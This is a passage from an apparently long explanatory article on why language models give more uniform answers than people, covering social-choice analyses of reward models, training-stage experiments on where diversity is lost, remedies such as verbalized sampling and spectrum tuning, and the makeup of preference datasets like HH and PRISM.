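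Published records of the first example that came to people's minds allowed Parikh to compare models with people in 20 categories. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, compared with 36% of people's. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. The models rarely gave some answers that were popular with people. *Orange* was the first fruit for 14% of people but came up in only 3 of 828 model answers.

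The comparison is inexact because the human participants were American undergraduates from around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, whereas the models had to give just one. Counting eight answers from each model could also distort the result, so Parikh repeated the analysis with one vote per model in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer then took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's.

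The question about countries was the exception. The people's answers were more alike than the models', probably because the people all came from the same country. Two-thirds of the Americans named the United States, whereas the models named it only twice in 820 answers and spread their choices over Japan, France, Canada and others.

Models also differ in how often their answers match those of other models. Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal, roughly −log₂ p, where p is the share of the other models' answers that match it. An answer that matches a quarter of the others scores 2 bits, and one that matches a thirty-second scores 5. The models' averages ranged from 1.00 bit for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Phi-4's score dropped by about 2 bits at a temperature of zero, so much of its apparent originality came from random sampling. When models didn't give the most common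 answer, they often gave the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

### From similar answers to shared values

The evidence that models resemble one another more than people do is now fairly good, but most of it comes from creative writing and trivial choices. In Infinity-Chat, 58% of the prompts ask for creative content, while only 4.1% ask for personal advice, 2.5% raise controversial questions and 2.3% are explicitly about values. Models that make the same trivial choices could still disagree about more serious subjects, such as divorce.

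A similarity score supports a conclusion about values only when two models give the same advice word for word, and so express the same values. Otherwise, the score may not reflect values. Among the replies to the mourner, for example, an embedding model may place "find comfort in your friends" and "find comfort in your faith" closer together than two secular suggestions.

Measuring a drop in variety also doesn't show which ideas have disappeared. *Narrowing the Horizon* makes this criticism of similarity studies, and adds that research on whose opinions models express doesn't measure the range of topics that models raise. The paper proposes counting the topics. It asks models for solutions to climate change, wording the request in 64 ways, then sorts the solutions into 48 topics and tracks which topics become rarer after post-training. A similar count of replies to a bereaved user could show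 whether models had stopped suggesting prayer while still making a wide range of secular suggestions.

Jiang and colleagues call their main example, "time is a river," a Western-centric metaphor and warn that its dominance may crowd out other traditions. That is possible, but neither they nor their critics collected metaphors from writers in different cultures. The multilingual study has human answers in 13 languages, but it measured how similar the answers were, not which values they expressed.

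## What the mathematics says a single preference score loses

One of several possible causes of models' uniform answers is that a standard reward model gives each answer one score, whoever is asking, so it has to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, can show what such a combination keeps and loses without anyone running a model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the results. Many of them assume unlimited data and perfect training, so a bigger dataset would not repair the losses they describe.

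### One vote per person

Suppose 100 people each choose once between a secular and a spiritual reply to the mourner, and 60 choose the secular one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a gap of ln(60/40) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405, between the two scores. At least three different populations would produce that gap:

- In a split population, 60 people always prefer the secular reply and 40 always prefer the spiritual one.
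- In an undecided population, everybody wavers and picks the secular reply 60% of the time.
- In a partly indifferent population, 30 people firmly prefer the secular reply, 10 firmly prefer the spiritual one, and 60 don't mind and toss a coin.

Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the data can't identify which population produced them. Polling a million people once each would give the same 60%. Asking each person twice would help, as long as they didn't just remember and repeat their first choice:

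| Population | Secular both times | Spiritual both times | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Undecided | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| Partly indifferent | 45% | 25% | 30% |

If the model always gives the secular reply, the undecided population loses little, but 40 people in the split population never get the reply they want.

Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each type of person is, under some conditions on the structure of their preferences. Asking people to pick the best of three answers or recording how long they take to choose can also help. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) focuses on the problem that the third population illustrates, where a forced choice between two answers can make people without a clear preference look like people who disagree. Some datasets contain many choices from each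 annotator, but standard reward training ignores which annotator made each choice.

### From 60/40 to 98/2

When developers train a language model to write high-scoring answers, they add a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. Write π_ref(y) for the starting model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) for the trained model's probability, and r(y) for the answer's score. Training tries to maximise

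Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models match and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

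π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

With two answers, training therefore multiplies the starting odds by exp(gap/β). In the example the gap is ln 1.5, so the multiplier is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. If the starting model gives the two replies equally often, the results are as follows:

| Penalty weight β | Secular reply | Spiritual reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

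For the same votes, the trained model happens to reproduce the split in opinion at β = 1 but almost always gives the majority's preferred answer at β = 0.1.

The starting odds also matter. Suppose the starting model gives the spiritual reply only 2% of the time, but 60% of people prefer it. At β = 0.1, training raises its share to 54%. If only 40% prefer it, its share falls to about 1 in 2,800. Training therefore nearly eliminates a view that is rare in the starting model and held by a minority of annotators.

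These figures assume that training reaches the exact maximum and that the model can set its probabilities for each prompt independently. Neither holds in real training, so the formula indicates the effect's direction and possible size, but experiments are needed to measure how much real models narrow. Some developers remove the disagreement even before training the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice, which means that a 60/40 vote and a 99/1 vote get the same label.

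### When the most beneficial answer comes last

With more than two answers, the reward model has to rank them all. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) considered data that leave out something that affects people's choices, such as their income or religion, which they call *hidden context*. They proved that the reward model then ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of being chosen over another answer.

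The proof starts from the scores that best fit the votes. With these scores, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the scores must rank answers in the same order as their actual average win rates. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn answers and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

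Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and have no use for information about Pell Grants, which the US government gives to low-income students. Here is a version with invented figures, for 80 high-income and 20 low-income students who always choose the answer that benefits them more:

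| Answer | Benefit to high-income students | Benefit to low-income students | Average benefit | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grants | 20 | 100 | 36 | 20% |
| Essay tips | 30 | 10 | 26 | 90% |
| Campus visits | 25 | 5 | 21 | 40% |

The information about grants has the highest average benefit but the lowest score. Each student gets one vote in each comparison, so a student who might need a grant to afford college counts the same as one who would find the essay tips handy.

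Counting the votes differently can't fix this. Suppose the information about grants were worth only 30 to the low-income students. They would still rank it first, so every vote would stay the same, but its average benefit would drop to 22 and the essay tips would become the best answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from choices alone. They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer, which at least shows developers where people may disagree.

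They also prove that a reward model trained on pooled preferences does rank answers by average benefit if people's differences from the average behave like independent random noise with the same spread for every answer. Disagreements about whether an explanation is clear might come close to meeting this condition. The college example fails it because the two groups differ by 80 points over the grants and by only 20 over each of the other answers. Replies about faith or abortion probably fail it too, since some divide people far more than others.

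It is also debatable whether the option with the highest average benefit should win. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences than an average does, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

If each answer had its own freely chosen score, the reward model would at least respect unanimous preferences. But a real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it relies on features that many answers share. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied how this affects two conditions that a fair voting rule might have to meet:

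- *Pareto optimality* means that if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score.
- *Pairwise majority consistency* means that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, then it does produce it.

They proved that Bradley–Terry training and a broad family of similar methods can violate both conditions. This holds even when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, each person's ranking also follows from some set of weights, and the reward model has everyone's complete ranking.

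To see how, take four replies to the mourner and two features:

| Reply | Words of advice | Words of consolation |
|---|---|---|
| P | 250 | 150 |
| Q | 150 | 150 |
| R | 50 | 50 |
| S | 49 | 51 |

Sixty people value both features but think a word of consolation is worth two words of advice, so they rank the replies P, Q, S, R. The other forty want as little advice as possible and rank them S, R, Q, P. All one hundred prefer S to R. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry weights are about 0.18 per hundred words of advice and 0.14 per hundred words of consolation, which puts R above S. Most of the comparisons are between replies of very different lengths, and these determine the weights. R and S differ by only one word in each feature, so ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit. The result also violates pairwise majority consistency, because a majority agrees with the ranking P, Q, S, R on every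 pair.

The mistake in this example is harmless, since R leads S by less than a thousandth of a point. Ge and colleagues prove that such failures can happen but don't estimate how common or serious they are in practice. Their proof also holds the features fixed, whereas developers often adjust them during training. However, Halpern and colleagues report that the failure of unanimity extends to some richer reward models. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), the source of that extension, suggests designing the set of comparisons so that ordinary training satisfies unanimity.

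Ge and colleagues also offer a voting rule that meets both conditions, though it still produces one ranking for everybody. It considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference and that the reward model could produce. Among the answers these rankings allow in first place, it picks the one that wins the most majority contests, then fills each later place the same way. The rule requires only the majority's preference in each pair and whether that preference is unanimous, so it doesn't need anyone's complete ranking.

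### How far average satisfaction can fall

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how well off people end up, which satisfying a list of conditions doesn't show. Its measure, *distortion*, is the average benefit of the best possible model divided by that of the model that training produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that people could get as little as a third of the benefit they might have had.

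The analysis assumes that every answer's benefit to every person lies between 0 and 1, and that every answer has some chance of appearing in a comparison. Each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry formula, picking x over y with probability 1/(1 + exp(−k(u(x) − u(y)))), where u is the benefit to that person. The number k measures how reliably people choose what benefits them more. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty weight.)

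Suppose k is 5 and about 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority almost always votes for the special answer, but the majority votes against it only 62% of the time because the difference matters little to them. As a result, every comparison between the special answer and another ends in a tie, as does every comparison between two of the others. The special answer has an average benefit of about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others, but the votes can't be used to tell it apart. If there are many answers, any voting rule will probably choose one of the others, which are about 2.5 times worse.

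If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

For k = 5 this is 2.53, and for large k it is roughly k/2. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number, or 6.4 for k = 5, and for large k its worst-case distortion is at least about k. With the penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially with k. DPO has the same problem because it is equivalent to RLHF in this setting.

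The exponential result depends on a contrived case in which the answers people compare are very different from those the starting model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two kinds of answers match, as they do when researchers sample the compared answers from the starting model. Worst-case figures are also a poor guide to typical cases. A 2026 follow-up by Oko and colleagues is subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", so the pessimistic reading is contested.

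*Nash learning from human feedback* drops the single score and treats training as a game between two models, which each model wins by giving answers that people prefer to the other's. It achieves the lowest distortion possible under the formula. If majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, the resulting model gives each of the three answers some of the time. But if majorities prefer one answer to each of the others, Nash learning without a penalty gives that answer every time. In the 60/40 example it would never give the spiritual reply, so a method can be the best available for average benefit without being pluralistic.

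### Answers that nobody was offered

All of these results concern answers that annotators could choose. Votes can't reveal a wish for a missing answer, such as the mourner's wish for a spiritual reply. Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example of someone who can pick an apple or a banana but really wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. Suppose that in each of two towns, 60 of 100 people choose the apple and the rest choose the banana. In one town, 90 of the 100 would have taken a mamey if offered one, and in the other, nobody would. The votes are the same, so any rule based only on them must reach the same conclusion about both towns and be wrong about at least one.

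The argument makes no assumptions about the rule, so it applies to Borda count, Nash learning and the rule of Ge and colleagues. It also holds no matter how many people vote or how often. A second vote from each person can show whether the 60/40 split reflects firm preferences, but it can't show that anyone wanted a mamey.

A reward model will still score the missing answer, based on its features. If annotators chose religious replies to other prompts, the model may correctly predict that some of them would like one here. That prediction relies on the assumption that preferences carry over between prompts, and it is possible only if religious replies appeared somewhere in the dataset. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with everyday prompts, on average only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included one expressing traditional values.

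### When one answer has to do

Pooling preferences can be useful when a system must choose a single action, as Wu and Bodhwani accept. A chatbot is often in a similar position, because it has to reply to a stranger whose beliefs it doesn't know.

The defence is a good answer to the 98/2 result. If a model can't tell who is asking, always giving the secular reply pleases 60% of people, while matching the division of opinion pleases only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The 98/2 model pleases just under 60%, so the sharpening is an improvement on this measure. It becomes a loss when the model could find out what the person wants or offer both replies, since it might then please nearly everyone.

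Borda count can also select a compromise that a simple majority vote would not. Suppose a third reply offers practical comfort and briefly mentions faith. Of 100 people, 51 rank the secular reply first, the mixed one second and the spiritual one last, while 49 rank the mixed reply first, the spiritual one second and the secular one last. The secular reply wins 51% of its comparisons with each of the others. The mixed reply, which nobody ranks last, comes first because it wins 49% against the secular one and 100% against the spiritual one, an average of 74.5%. Halpern and colleagues note that the rule favours broadly acceptable answers over ones with deeper but narrower support, and report the classic objection that this rewards blandness.

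The compromise is fragile, though. Borda count gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. If the 51 pretended to prefer the spiritual reply to the mixed one, the mixed reply's average would fall to 49% and the secular reply would win. The result also depends on which answers people compare. If the spiritual reply made up less than 2% of the candidates, the mixed reply would have few chances to beat it, and the secular reply would win even if everyone voted honestly.

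Near-copies cause the same problem, because ten paraphrases of the secular reply crowd out comparisons with anything else. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. The correction requires a measure of how similar two answers are, and embeddings measure this imperfectly.

Needing a single answer doesn't justify overruling a unanimous preference, so the result of Ge and colleagues still applies wherever their assumptions hold. The college example is a problem only for someone who thinks that average benefit is the right goal and that benefits can be compared between people. The argument from missing candidates doesn't depend on any such goal, because even a developer who only wants an acceptable compromise needs a person or model to write the mixed reply before people can vote for it.

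## Training experiments on where the sameness begins

Preference training can in principle nearly eliminate an answer that only a minority prefers, but it may not be what makes real models alike. The sameness could begin earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, if a handful of people or models wrote the example answers. It could also begin in pretraining, if the training text made "time is a river" the most likely metaphor and later stages only make that tendency more visible. Developers need to know which stage is responsible, because changing the preference data, the example answers or pretraining may achieve little if the sameness comes from a different stage.

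Researchers who made early comparisons attributed the sameness to *alignment*, a common name for post-training. Robert Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF reduces variety, and Murthy and colleagues (2025) found that alignment reduces conceptual diversity. West and Potts (2025) found that base models beat aligned ones at tasks that call for unpredictable answers.

Comparing a finished assistant with its base model can't show which training stage caused the differences between them. Newer studies therefore use open models whose developers published a copy after every stage.

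### The same prompts after each stage

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested two sizes each of the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models. Both families went through SFT, then DPO, then *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. They gave each copy 100 prompts from Infinity-Chat, collected 50 answers per prompt at a temperature of 1, and averaged the cosine similarity between answers.

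| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Most prompts already scored above 0.7 after SFT, before any preference training. The ranking of prompts by how uniform their answers were also changed little from stage to stage, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the sameness precedes preference training.

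The Tülu figures fit that conclusion less well than the OLMo ones. If variety is 1 minus the similarity, DPO removed about a third of the variety left in the Tülu models after SFT, compared with roughly 15% for OLMo. Since metaphors with different ideas can have a similarity of about 0.7, the Tülu averages after SFT are weak evidence of shared ideas. The comparison also leaves out the base models, which don't reliably answer a plain question, so it can't show how much variety SFT removed.

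### Adding metaphors to the training data

To test whether SFT creates the sameness or reveals it, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a ...". None of the 30 metaphors dealt with the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images that the fine-tuned model later produced most often.

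The trained model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. It most often used a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language, while its metaphors for hope were more mixed. Averaged over the five topics, the most common image appeared in 39% of the answers. The metaphor examples had taught the model a format but not these images, so its preference for them probably came from pretraining.

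Next, the team added a single metaphor for each topic, paired with the exact prompt it would use in the test. It trained a separate model for each kind of image:

- When the example used the image that the model already favoured, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers, depending on the topic.
- When the example used the sixth most common image, it reached only 1% to 12%.
- When the example used an implausible image from food, the model didn't pick it up.

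One of the food examples began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". Training used this sentence 14 times as the answer to the test prompt, once in each pass through the data. A river was still the model's most common image, appearing in 48% of its metaphors about time.

Fortier and colleagues infer that SFT can amplify a habit but can't introduce one. However, in their follow-up, the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the data contained five to seven copies of it, whereas one copy was enough for the model to learn a plausible image. They consider even one copy a strong test, because models converge on many answers that never appear in their post-training data.

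But a full-sized SFT dataset can contain millions of examples, and a pattern can recur in it far more than seven times. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock pattern in models' stories, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

The conclusion doesn't mention another effect of the implausible examples. When the team repeated the experiment and updated all the model's parameters instead of a small add-on, the photograph's share of the nostalgia metaphors fell from 79% to 32%, and no answer used the cupcake from the added example. Part of the fall may be chance variation between training runs, but it suggests that an odd example can make a model's most common answer less frequent without replacing it.

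### Getting a base model to repeat itself

If pretraining creates the preference, a base model should show it without any fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 with three kinds of prompt. The basic version read "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and left the model to continue. The second put three well-known metaphors, such as life as a journey, first. The third began with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot might.

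The basic prompt produced varied and rather messy continuations, including some that compared time to a rubber band or a worm. With the chatbot opening, 87% of Llama's metaphors for time used a river, while 85% of OLMo's and 76% of Qwen's used a thief. The effect was weaker on other topics. Qwen's most common image for nostalgia, a ghost, appeared in only 16% of its metaphors.

So a base model can be as repetitive as an assistant, depending on the prompt. In another test, when the prompt gave three conventional metaphors as examples, 99% of the answers about time used a river or a thief. With three less familiar examples, only 29% did, and the rest used 26 different images.

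Another problem with the chatbot opening is that recent pretraining data contain text written by earlier chatbots. Fortier and colleagues suspect that this is why Qwen3 needed so little prompting to converge. Some habits that seem to come from human writing may instead come from older assistants. The team didn't search the pretraining data to check, though a preliminary analysis suggested that how often an image appears there doesn't by itself predict convergence.

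Post-training can also change which cliché is most common in a model's answers. The smaller OLMo base model most often described time as a thief, but the published sample answers from its post-trained versions all describe time as a river.

### How much variety each stage removes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, conclude that post-training data shape the loss of variety, which appears to contradict this account. They compared versions of the smaller OLMo 3 model with its base model on 15 kinds of task, with 16 answers per prompt. Their main measure was the average cosine distance between answers (1 minus the cosine similarity).

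The developers had trained three lines of models from the same base. *Think* models, which write out their reasoning before answering, were trained in SFT on about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. *Instruct* models started from the fine-tuned Think model and had a second round of SFT on examples from more varied sources. *RL-Zero* models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning. The table gives each stage's effect in percentage points of the base model's variety.

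| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The second round of SFT raised the Instruct line's variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's. Imitating broader examples restored some of the variety that narrow examples had removed, though some of the recovery may come from retraining a model that had already narrowed. DPO then removed most of the gain, and both lines finished with about the same variety.

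The two studies measure different things, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Fortier and colleagues traced a model's most common answer largely to pretraining, while Karouzos and colleagues measured how often a model gives any other answer. A base model that most often writes about rivers can still write about worms, as the basic prompt showed, and post-training makes such answers rarer. The studies do disagree about the remedy. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse SFT data would help much, whereas the results for the Instruct line suggest that such data helps until DPO begins.

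Models also don't all lose variety at the same stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it, the reverse of the pattern in the Think line. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the data, answers can also be more varied than the target researchers want to match.

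Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, since sixteen answers to a maths problem vary more if half of them are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, under 10% of the narrowing remained on one programming test, 57% to 64% on maths, and 83% on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a model judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety in stories, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time.

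The loss of variety is worrying on contested questions, which Karouzos and colleagues tested with prompts from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. On these prompts, the Think line lost 78% of the base model's variety. A program that checks whether two texts contradict each other still found many contradictions among the Think line's answers. The researchers can't tell whether the contradictions reflect different points of view or confusion, and they warn that their measures don't identify which perspectives disappear.

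### Raters who prefer familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one that proposed negatively correlated sampling) argue that annotators systematically favour familiar text, which may lead preference training to amplify the base model's habits. They call this tendency *typicality bias* and report finding it in preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises the evidence as showing that annotators tend to choose the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct.

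A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose a base model uses a river for 60% of its metaphors about time, a thief for 30% and a spider for 10%, and annotators think all three equally good but slightly prefer familiar ones. Suppose also that this preference adds 0.1 × ln(π_ref) to each answer's score, where π_ref is the base model's probability. With a penalty weight of 0.1, maximising the penalised reward makes each new probability proportional to the square of the old one. The river's share rises to 78%, while the thief's falls to 20% and the spider's to 2%. Collecting more choices from the same annotators wouldn't help, because the reward model would only learn their bias more accurately.

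Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose *verbalized sampling*, a remedy that needs no training. The prompt asks for several answers at once, each with a probability. The technology news site VentureBeat gives the wording as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." A model asked for one joke tends to tell its most typical one every time, but if asked for five it has to include at least some others. A program can then pick one of the five at random according to the stated probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

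Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that verbalized sampling produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as a direct request, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety. But the model has to write five answers for every one the user sees. It is also doubtful that the probabilities add anything. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for many answers without probabilities, and found that verbalized sampling did about as well or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

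The gain in creative writing also doesn't show whether the method widens the range of values or only the wording.

### Rewarding rare answers

Developers can also change which answers preference training reinforces. Ordinary DPO on a model's own answers usually contrasts the one with the highest reward with the one with the lowest. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues changed how the pair is chosen:

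1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the range of scores form an acceptable group, and answers near the bottom form a poor one. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 30%, these are the answers above 7 and below 3.
3. The *rarest* acceptable answer becomes the chosen one, and the *commonest* poor answer becomes the rejected one.
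4. DPO trains the model on that pair.

Rarity can be measured by low probability under the model, by uncommon words, or by a model judge. With a threshold of zero, the method is ordinary DPO.

The team started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant and asked it 10,000 times to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job. More than 10% of the people were named Astrid. On average across the three attributes, the number of different values was 24% of the number of valid answers. Ordinary DPO, with fresh answers generated throughout training, cut this to 9%, while the new method raised it to 54% with about the same quality score. Because the starting model was already a finished assistant, the result is evidence against Fortier and colleagues' doubts about fixing the problem after alignment, at least for names and jobs.

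Stories showed more of a trade-off between diversity and quality. When models had to list five words for a story with a given title, the new method at a 30% threshold gave 74.6% more diversity than DPO, with a 6.4% drop in quality. A higher threshold increased diversity further but also lowered quality further. In full stories, a threshold of 50% raised the number of different words from 708 under DPO to 921 and lowered the quality score from 0.164 to 0.153. These scores came from a reward model, which may have the same familiarity bias, so readers might have rated the unusual stories higher or lower.

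Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test values. If 2% of a model's replies are spiritual, a pool of 100 will contain at least one about 87% of the time, compared with 8% for a pool of four. But the procedure could still fail the mourner in two ways. The reward model may have learned mostly from secular choices and could give the spiritual reply a low score, or a secular reply with unusual wording could count as rarer. A developer who cares about values would need a measure of rarity based on the values that replies express.

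### Training on many answers to the same question

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, replaced the usual post-training. They gathered more than 90 tasks that have no single right answer, including survey responses, people's ratings of chatbots, poems and draws of random numbers. Each training example gave a description of the task, then many outputs from the same source in random order. They trained a base model to predict these outputs one after another.

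The model predicts the first output from the description alone. If 60% of the people who fit a description say yes and 40% say no, it minimises its average error by giving those answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. Each later output adds evidence about the source, such as a particular person's previous answers, and the model has to adjust its predictions to fit. No part of this procedure rewards the model for always choosing the majority answer.

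The team used 22 tasks that each have many possible answers whose validity can be checked. They asked models in three families for 100 answers and counted the different valid ones. Given only a description of the task, the base models averaged 5.8 different valid answers, the standard assistants 11.7 and the spectrum-tuned models 36.7. The base models mostly wrote invalid answers, while the assistants repeated answers.

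The team also compared the models with public opinion, using GlobalOpinionQA questions that it had kept out of training. The figures are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are the square of the distance used in the earlier survey studies. Lower figures mean a closer match to public opinion.

| Model family | Base | Standard assistant | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
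| Qwen3 | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Even if the base models had learned clichés, their answers to opinion questions split much more like the public's than the assistants' answers did, so much of the narrowing of opinions happens after pretraining. Spectrum Tuning mostly preserves the base model's spread and makes it usable. Across seven datasets and three model families, it matched populations better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one.

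The tuning did little to help models predict a particular person's views. After seeing some of a World Values Survey respondent's answers, the tuned Gemma model predicted others correctly 42.6% of the time, against 42.1% for the base model and 40.4% for the assistant. But the tuned model's confidence was much closer to its accuracy, differing by an average of less than one percentage point, against 22 for the assistant.

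Spectrum-tuned models generally did worse than standard models on tests of general ability, and about as well as their base models. People also judged the Gemma models' replies to chat prompts. On one set of 100 prompts, the spectrum-tuned model produced more distinct, usable replies than the standard or base model. On another set, from Infinity-Chat, it did no better than the base model, and it often ignored instructions such as a word limit.

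This intervention has the most direct evidence of the three for widening the range of opinions as well as wording, but that evidence comes from questions with fixed options.

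## Who labels preference data, and what difference it makes

The training methods discussed so far take the human choices as given, regardless of who makes them. Asking a wider range of people seems likely to help a model serve people who disagree. How much it helps depends on how far their choices would differ from those of the current labelers, and on what developers do with conflicting choices.

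### A crowd of about twenty

One standard preference dataset is HH ("helpful and harmless"), from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was built. Experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, chatted with Anthropic's models. After each message, a worker saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one.

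The team found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. It judged these workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, kept some of them, and hired more people through Upwork, a site for freelancers. It had also tried workers from other countries, but spot checks suggested that their data were considerably worse. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons in the published dataset, all in English, from 115 annotators.

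Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method, so they let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. The published data doesn't identify who made each choice, which is a serious gap for anyone studying disagreement. Researchers can't check whether a worker who preferred a blunt answer to one prompt also preferred blunt answers to others, which would help distinguish a stable taste from a mistake. They also can't retrain a model with less weight on the busiest 20 workers.

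Each prompt also has a single annotator. When Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. As with the 60/40 vote on the mourner's replies, the disagreement could come from firm differences of opinion or from inconsistent choices, and we can't tell which from one choice per prompt.

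Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, so a worker who found an answer appalling had no more influence than one who found it long-winded.

Earlier choices influenced which answers later workers saw. In about 54,000 of the comparisons, each answer was usually the best of 16, as scored by a reward model trained on the first batch of choices. If the first workers disliked some kind of answer, later workers would rarely have seen it.

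### More people, with profiles

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Hannah Rose Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to fix several of these problems. They recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the US and UK censuses by age, ethnicity and gender. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from an AI model. Most then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something that people around them disagree on. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the highest-rated model continued the conversation.

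| | HH | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% |
| Choices linked to individuals | No | Yes |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Answers to the opening message | 2 | Up to 4 |

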